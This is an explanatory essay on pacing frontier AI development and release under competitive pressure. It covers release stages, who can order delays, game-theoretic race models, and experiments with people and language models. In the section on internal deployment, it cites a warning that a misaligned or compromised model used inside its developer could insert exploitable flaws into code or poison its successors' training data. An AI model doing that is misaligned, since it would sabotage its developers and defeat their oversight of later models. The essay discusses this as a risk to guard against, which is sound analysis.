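# Pacing AI deployment under competitive pressure

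## What can be slowed, and who decides

Pacing means deliberately developing or releasing AI more slowly than one could, so that testing and safeguards can keep up. It matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Each company gains by releasing before its rivals, but a later release may be better for the people who use the models or are affected by them.

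Pacing AI development means slowing it without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators checking the work. He thinks a delay is worth little unless somebody knows what the extra time is for. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might fail.

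A model can be delayed at several stages. The people who can order a delay change along the way, and mistakes get harder to correct at later stages.

### From training to published weights

Developing a model begins with a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first phase, pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers. The developer's leadership can postpone a run, or stop it partway, more or less on its own authority. Governments mostly influence this stage indirectly, through policies on access to chips and data. Almost everything is still reversible,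 because the developer can delete a model that nobody has used and lose only time and money.

Observers easily confuse a delay to pretraining with a delay at a later stage. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had also paused general releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and limited its own staff's use of one model, but those were separate decisions. Anyone judging a developer's restraint needs to know which date moved. Customers may not notice a pretraining delay for months, whereas a paused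 release withholds a model that already exists.

A developer's own staff usually get a new model first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. Staff use these models in the company's own research to write code, generate training data and test other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. A manager can cut off access to the model in minutes, but tracing all the code and data it produced takes far longer, and some of it may already have shaped the next model.

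Outsiders have little say over how developers use their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used the model. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what developers should disclose. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes going further and having a legislature impose a wait. Staff could use a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some point in training) only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. Training could continue during the wait, partly because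 blocking it would tempt developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

A wait of that kind would cover systems that companies use only internally, which a delay in public release would not affect. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may increasingly keep their best systems for themselves, because a model that automates AI research helps the leading company pull further ahead.

After its staff, a developer can give access to chosen outsiders, such as evaluators, security defenders or a handful of customers. This staged access is a form of staged release, in which a developer makes a system available in steps to more users or for more uses and makes a decision before each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API (users send requests to a model running on someone else's machines),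 downloadable, and fully open. A developer that keeps the model on machines it controls can watch for abuse, revoke an account or withdraw a version. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) notes that an update or a shutdown disrupts little when a model has only a few users. The developer normally chooses the testers, though a government may want a say in the choice. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported a request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

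General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The developer can still patch or suspend the service, but by then customers have built products on it, and a patch can't undo harm already done to third parties. A product and its underlying model can also become available on different dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deploying a system, meaning a model with its interface, filters and tools, from releasing the model itself.

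Some developers go on to publish a model's weights, a step that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can publish the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot recall them afterwards because anyone can copy the file. Training on a small number of harmful examples can remove the model's safety training, and one skilled team can then post the altered version for people who could not have made it themselves. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a fix, but the fix helps only those who choose to install it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that licence terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce, and that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

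Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to apply a stricter danger threshold to open weights than to a hosted model, and to finish worst-case testing before releasing them. They still see value in openness. Published weights let outside researchers inspect a model, let hospitals keep data on their own premises, and spread power beyond a few companies, so waiting has drawbacks here too. Their example of a middle course is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which helped write the framework and so is describing its own conduct. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after safety evaluations were complete.

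### Development, release and adoption

Development can be slowed by training later or using models less to build their successors, and release can also be slowed. Adoption is a separate stage with its own pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods, making products, and adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology. A technology can be available but little used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to rebuild their plants and reorganize the work around it. Use of AI has grown since 2024, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of AI's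 effects more than capability does.

A hospital can spend two years piloting a model after its developer releases it. A developer can also delay a release while it keeps training, which makes the eventual jump in capability larger for the public. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) complained about slow adoption in the same month that Amodei asked for slower development, and both could be right.

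How reassuring slow adoption is depends on where one expects harm to come from. If it comes from ordinary institutions relying on tools they do not understand, cautious buyers and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, already slow that reliance. They do not stop a criminal from using a tool on the day it is released, or a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it. Those dangers call for delaying release or development.

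### Who can say no

By default, the developer decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that even the well-known schemes for staged or restricted access are choices a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer access tiers instead. Özcan and colleagues divide the parties into those who build and fund models, those who evaluate them and set standards, and those who implement and enforce rules. An evaluator can find and report a fault, but stopping a release requires the developer's consent or a law.

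Amodei has compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them. According to The New Republic, Amodei has himself proposed that government should "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it judges too risky. Once a product is available, hospitals, firms and agencies can each refuse it for themselves, but the patients, employees or citizens they use it on seldom get a formal vote at any stage.

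### What speed buys, and for whom

A developer that moves fast earns revenue sooner and gathers users, whose feedback it can use to improve the model. It may also keep a first-mover advantage, the extra market share that goes to whoever releases first. Investors watch for this. In June 2026, The New Republic put Anthropic's valuation near $1 trillion and OpenAI's at $862 billion. Researchers like to work where the best models are. Governments see national advantage in having the leading companies at home, and Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. All this encourages racing, developing or releasing as fast as possible because rivals may otherwise get ahead.

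Competition for talent can instead encourage responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals grew interested in the practice once candidates told them this. This is an executive's account of his own company, and it does not measure how strong the incentive is compared with revenue.

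People weigh these gains against the principle that human welfare comes before efficiency. *Navigating the AI Open Seas* (2026) gives a typical version, that AI should "serve the common good rather than narrow commercial or efficiency-driven ends". The principle does not always favor delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and every month of waiting harms a patient in that position. Under this principle, a developer should justify a release date by what it does for the people affected, and count saved labor or a lead over a rival only so far as those people benefit. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) says that responsible-innovation frameworks emphasize public engagement, transparency and foresight, among other things. For a release, that would mean consulting the people affected before fixing the date, publishing what the tests covered,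 and working out in advance how the product might fail.

### One product, several defensible dates

A hypothetical triage assistant ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency. It needs thirty seconds for each patient, while a nurse needs five minutes. In a trial of 4,000 patients at two city hospitals, it did as well as experienced nurses, but only 60 of those patients were children. It made no dangerous errors with those 60, but because the group was so small, the true error rate for children could still be almost 5%, or about one child in twenty, at the 95% confidence level.

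The director of an overcrowded hospital, where people get sicker in the waiting room, wants the assistant this month. A children's doctor wants to wait for a proper trial with children. The company has a rival four months behind and wants to sign contracts now. A regulator, whose approval would put the assistant into hundreds of hospitals at once, worries that the same error could occur in all of them. They disagree about how to treat an unknown risk and whose patients would bear it, even if they all accept the trial results.

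The children's doctor can point to a real precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a sepsis-prediction tool, sold by the hospital-software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

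Some of the disagreement goes away if the hospital deploys the assistant in stages instead of on a single date. It could use the assistant for adults now, with a nurse checking each ranking, and leave children out until there are results from a larger trial. It could also switch the assistant off if something went wrong, but cutting the nurses' posts would make that hard, whatever the developer did.

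Anyone who has to set such a date, or judge someone else's, faces decisions in a rough order. The first step is to examine why competitive pressure pushes every developer toward an earlier date than each would choose alone, and whether it really makes them less careful. The second is to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of haste. If decision-makers choose to go ahead in part, they next design the stages and set release criteria, the test results or other conditions that the product must meet before each stage begins. This practice has a longer history in medicine and driving. If they choose to wait, someone has to hold back a product that is ready to sell. After that, they have to consider whether rivals will also slow down while each remains free to choose its own speed and, if not, what it would take to bind them all to a common rule.

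## Why competing developers move faster than each would choose alone

A developer with no rivals can keep testing an AI system until further tests are no longer worthwhile. Once it has a rival, every extra month of testing also raises the chance that the rival releases first. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this pressure. In all of them, competition can make firms less careful than they would like to be, but when this happens varies by model, and in one of them competition can also make firms wait too long. Much of the variation comes from different assumptions about the prize and about who gets hurt.

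### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race that later papers have built on. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

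A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works. If any team causes a disaster, every team receives 0. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway, so all the danger in the model comes from competition.

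Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. If it chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ, since that is the chance that its AI works. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

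s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it in its extension of the model.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader takes every precaution only when its lead reaches 0.8. The second team loses in all of these cases, but at the smaller leads the leader takes risks because that team could otherwise catch up.

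More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's lead tends to be smaller. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, the average lead is a third of that maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. A higher maximum makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on capability and less on cutting precautions.

The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. The company selling the triage assistant had a four-month lead over a rival, but nobody knows how to convert that lead into units of safety. The model also assumes that there is one winner and that each developer chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers release one system after another and can change their practices between releases.

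### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows either capability. The chance is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when both teams know both capabilities.

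A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in. In this example it chooses complete safety, because a small cut in precautions would reduce safety at least as much as it raised the team's chance of winning. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams' capabilities are public, two strong teams can see that they are close, and the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

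In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams have no information about capabilities, but full disclosure can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging only up to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60% with no information, 73% when everything is public and 82% when each team knows only its own capability.

This is a weak argument for secrecy among today's developers. They already know how their own models perform, which rules out the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The teams in their analysis choose only once, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other over time, and seeing a rival stop can make stopping easier.

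### Firms that copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, instead of calculating their best move. A race has a fixed number of steps. Each step brings in some income from products, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, at speed v, but if it is unsafe throughout the race, it loses everything with probability p. A third type starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a related game.

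In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two firms sharing the prize reach it v times as fast if both cut corners on safety, but they then lose it with probability p, the risk of disaster. The pair is therefore better off being safe when (1 − p)v < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. If cutting corners makes firms 1.5 times as fast, being safe is better when the risk of disaster is above 33%.

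Firms that copy success do not start acting safely when p reaches 33%, because an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe strategies spread only when p > 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% in this example. Between 33% and 78%, a rule that makes everyone act safely leaves the firms better off. Above 78%, the rule changes nothing because the firms act safely anyway. Below 33%, it does harm because it slows down work for which the extra speed was worth the risk. The range in which regulation helps gets wider when more than two firms take part in each race, because a single unsafe firm can beat all the careful ones.

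"Better" here means a higher average payoff for the firms in the race. The model leaves out patients, customers and everyone else whom a disaster might hurt, and counting them would lower the 33% threshold. It therefore doesn't show that the public should accept a 30% chance of catastrophe for faster progress. The more useful lesson for a regulator is that the same safety rule can help, do nothing or do harm, depending on how dangerous the work is.

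The firms in this simulation are also equally connected to one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common in almost all the conditions they tried. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of its firms. But both papers model large populations, and frontier AI has so few developers that gradual copying may describe it poorly.

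### Whether more firms means more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI turns out to be catastrophic. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

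When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Suppose, for example, that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 60%. Building AGI is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 to the winner, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −60, so it would rather be the winner. Dziuda gives the same reason in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), explaining that a firm that stays out suffers from the catastrophe too, so it may as well try to win.

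This may help explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that also binds its rivals relieves the pressure to spend less on safety. In this model, a firm can also gain by committing to a slower pace if its rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too.

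The number of firms also affects whether limiting access to computing power makes AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three developers.

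It does not follow that governments should encourage AI companies to merge. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the same economists, presents a model with the opposite result. Its players compete through a risky activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Even in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. The number of firms also depends partly on the race itself. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) concludes that only the most competitive teams will take part if the winner takes everything.

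### Releasing first, or letting a rival find out

These models are mainly about how carefully firms develop AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when to release a product that already exists, which is closer to a release manager's decision.

Releasing first might pay for two reasons besides user feedback and the use of strong internal models to build their successors. Customers who have built a product into their work find it expensive to switch, especially once an assistant has learned their habits. Frontier models also keep getting more expensive to build, so a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. However, Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an edge when rivals can get the same data or when a model soon stops learning from it. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic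 Risk* (2025), the advantage of moving first tends to make AGI developers undervalue waiting, because each is so afraid of coming second.

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. Testing never rejects a safe product but may miss a flaw. Releasing a product shows for certain whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product at the end of the period. If only one firm releases now and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

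The table applies their formulas to three imaginary markets. A safe product with the whole market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe product costs its seller 1 in liability, or half that if the firms share the market. The two products are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe.

| | Chance that the products are unsafe | Share of flaws that testing finds | First mover's later market share | Each firm's profit if both wait | Each firm's profit if both release now | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting while the rival releases |
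|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 55% | 100% | 80% | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 |
| Market B | 55% | 100% | 65% | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.193 | 0.158 |
| Market C | 59% | 80% | 60% | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

If both firms release now in market A, there is a 45% chance that the products are safe and each firm earns half of the market for two periods, and a 55% chance that they are unsafe and each firm pays half of the liability. The entry for each firm's expected profit is therefore 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.175. The firms would make the same choices if flaws were much less likely and the liability were larger. For example, a 10% chance of a flaw with a liability of 11 doubles every profit in markets A and B, which leaves the firms' choices unchanged.

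In market A, each firm earns more by releasing now than by testing first, whatever the other does. Releasing now earns a firm 0.260 instead of 0.225 if its rival tests first, and 0.175 instead of 0.090 if its rival also releases now. Both therefore release untested products, although each would have earned more if both had tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

Market B differs only in that the first mover keeps 65% of the market instead of 80%. Each firm now prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. It is therefore stable for both firms to wait or for both to release. Fear that the other will release first can be enough to make both release, which is the worse outcome.

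In market C, testing misses a fifth of flaws and releasing first brings little advantage. The best way to find out whether the products are safe is to release one, but each firm would rather free-ride on its rival's experience. A firm that waits while its rival releases learns whether its own product is safe without having to release it, and expects to earn 0.164. So neither releases, even though each would earn more if both did.

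When competing products are similar, free-riding is more attractive, because a firm can learn more about its own product from a rival's failure. But when testing is good, similarity also makes a race to the bottom more likely. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the first mover expects to face a competitor later and gains more from its head start. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because so many products are built on a few underlying models.

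The firms in market C wait longer than is best for their own profits, but not necessarily longer than is best for society. Under the formulas for market C, society is better off if both firms wait when the harm from an unsafe product is more than about 1.1 times what a safe one is worth to its seller and customers over one period. The case for learning by release also depends on being able to withdraw a flawed product, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

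### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is accurate for some markets but not for AI in general. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Market A fits this description exactly. Market B is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In market C, each side is tempted to wait. Only moderate differences in the three markets' numbers produce these different games.

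Han and colleagues find the same thing in their model of short races. When unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of disaster is between 33% and 67%. Below 33%, both firms are better off racing. Above 67%, the game is a stag hunt, but firms that copy one another still end up racing if the risk is below 78%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses gets the value of winning if the AI behaves as intended and the loss from doom if it does not. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom passes 10%, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Above that level, neither side wants to break a pause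 the other is keeping. Using a different model, Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

I think this argument is right about the mathematics, but it makes agreement look easier than it is.

Both sides have to believe the danger is above the crossover point. A leader who puts the chance of doom at 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma even if the other side, at 20%, does not. The crossover also depends on how much each side values winning. A commenter on the post notes that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may value winning enormously. Even in a stag hunt, each side needs some way to check that the other has stopped.

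The race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the second team's is 0.05. If the second team could promise not to overtake, the leader could be completely safe, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.2 respectively. But the second team could then get almost 0.8 by breaking its promise, so the leader would be unwise to rely on that promise.

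### What would weaken the pressure

A firm should be more careful if a disaster hurts it more than its rivals. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions a military parallel, which is that biological attacks may be rare because the weapons can easily infect whoever uses them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster ruins everyone, so staying behind doesn't protect a team. If a rival's disaster instead left the second team no worse off than the rival's success would, staying behind would be worth 1 − e for certain, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 1 − e + Δ. In the example, that raises safety from 0.25 to 0.4.

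Liability can have a similar effect on release dates. In market A, raising the liability from 1 to more than about 1.06 lets both firms wait if each expects the other to. Above about 1.31, each firm waits whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm with no competitors would choose the best date for society if it paid for the harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers per unit of profit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, it should pay a quarter of the harm. However, no firm can pay more than it owns, so liability works less well against the largest disasters. It also leaves other motives for haste in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two of these, impatience and the contest for first place, from the harm that a firm's risks impose on others.

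Customers can also punish a firm by refusing to buy products they know are unsafe. This matters more in longer races. In the short races of Han and colleagues, the prize is worth 100 for each step, while the whole market for products at each step is worth only 4, so an unsafe firm loses little if its customers leave. In a very long race, most of a firm's earnings come from products. If nobody ever exposes unsafe firms, always-safe firms win out over always-unsafe ones only when the risk of disaster is above about 64%. If an unsafe firm has a 50% chance of exposure at each step, safe firms win out even with no risk of disaster. Han and colleagues warn that firms can then be more cautious than is in their own interest, though their analysis again leaves out harm to outsiders. Customers also can't punish a firm unless they recognize that its product is unsafe. Hospitals, for example, could not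 tell from Epic's internal validation that its sepsis tool would miss most cases.

Finally, firms have less reason to race if they would still benefit a lot from coming second. In the formula Δ/e, halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half of its prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own victory, enmity in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If the firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.4. The firms would also have to trust the winner to pay, even though it might by then be powerful enough to refuse.

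For ordinary products, a smaller first-mover advantage has the same effect. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage through public support for open-weight models, which give customers cheaper alternatives to the leader's product. But if the advantage becomes too small, firms may start waiting for each other to go first, as they do in market C.

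## Checking whether competition really reduces caution

Models of competition describe when a rival would make a developer less careful. It is harder to establish whether that has happened, because nobody can observe how careful OpenAI or Google would have been without rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that researchers have to demonstrate the effect separately in each setting. The evidence so far comes mainly from one experiment with people, a version of it with language models, and what companies did when rivals were close.

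*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists. One participant predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as had happened with cars and chemicals. This prediction rests on an analogy with other industries, so it is weaker evidence than observations of AI developers.

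### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 340 people who completed an online race in pairs. Each person played a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 points each.

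Players also earned a few points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The risk of choosing Unsafe came at the end, when the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Losers could not suffer a setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

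Suppose Ana and Ben play the 60% version. In round 1, Ana is Safe and Ben is Unsafe, so Ana has 1 step and 0.6 points while Ben has 1.5 steps and 2.4 points. In round 2, Ana switches to Unsafe to keep up, and Ben stays Unsafe. Ana now has 2.5 steps and 2.6 points, and Ben has 3 steps and 4.4 points. If Ana wins, her risk of a setback is 30% because she has been Unsafe in half of the rounds. Ben's risk if he wins is 60% because he has been Unsafe in both. Ana can draw level at 4 steps if she is Unsafe in round 3 and Ben is Safe.

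These rules strongly reward a small amount of recklessness. In a nine-round race (the average length), two players who are always Safe end up with 59 points each. If one of them is Unsafe once, that player takes only a 6.7% risk of a setback to win the whole prize, and can expect about 103 points. But if both are Unsafe throughout, each can expect only 27. In the 10% version, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both were always Safe, so being Unsafe throughout doesn't lower the pair's expected scores.

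In every version, people chose Unsafe more than half the time from the second round on: 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. They also measured each player's taste for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict Unsafe play.

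The clearest other pattern in the data was that players tended to follow their opponent. After a round in which a player had been Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, that means a chance of about 65%. In a separate analysis that gives each pair its own general level of recklessness, the figure is only 57%, and the association narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That analysis may understate the effect, since a pair can be reckless because its members copy each other.

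The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind was associated with a rise in the chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. The pattern reverses slightly after a player's own Unsafe move. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. This could partly be because players who prefer Unsafe development get ahead by choosing it, which would hide some of the effect of fear of falling behind.

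The difference between the 10% version and the others is also uncertain. The researchers added that version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. After they accounted for players' backgrounds and the course of the race, the difference was no longer significant.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made anyone less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risks when a risk could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. Those studies support the idea that competition reduces caution, though their results varied with factors such as a player's standing and previous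 wins. The AI race experiment adds moderate evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals. Its players were members of the public who could lose a few pounds and could not hurt anybody else, while managers of AI companies and the people outside those companies have far more at stake.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared those players with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%.

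Players differed in ways that an average doesn't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe at almost every opportunity when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high, which is roughly the strategy with the highest payoff for the pair. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at all three risk levels. The researchers also grouped players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 player fell into just two.

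The models' choices also seemed to depend on different factors. In a statistical model that predicted Unsafe play, the opponent's last move had 48% of the weight for people, by far the most of any factor. For GPT-5-nano it had 4%, and the gap between the players had 44%. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, with 51% on the opponent's last move, although it played Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

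Recklessness did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano was Unsafe 16% of the time in three-player races, 27% with four players and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

A sentence describing a company's executive as more or less fond of risk had a much larger effect. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company asked a model for advice on a release date, the answer might therefore depend mostly on which model it used and how it described the job.

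It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When the researchers tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. Even if they do, their choices are weak evidence of how executives act under pressure, and should not replace the missing experiment on people without rivals.

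### Google's response to ChatGPT

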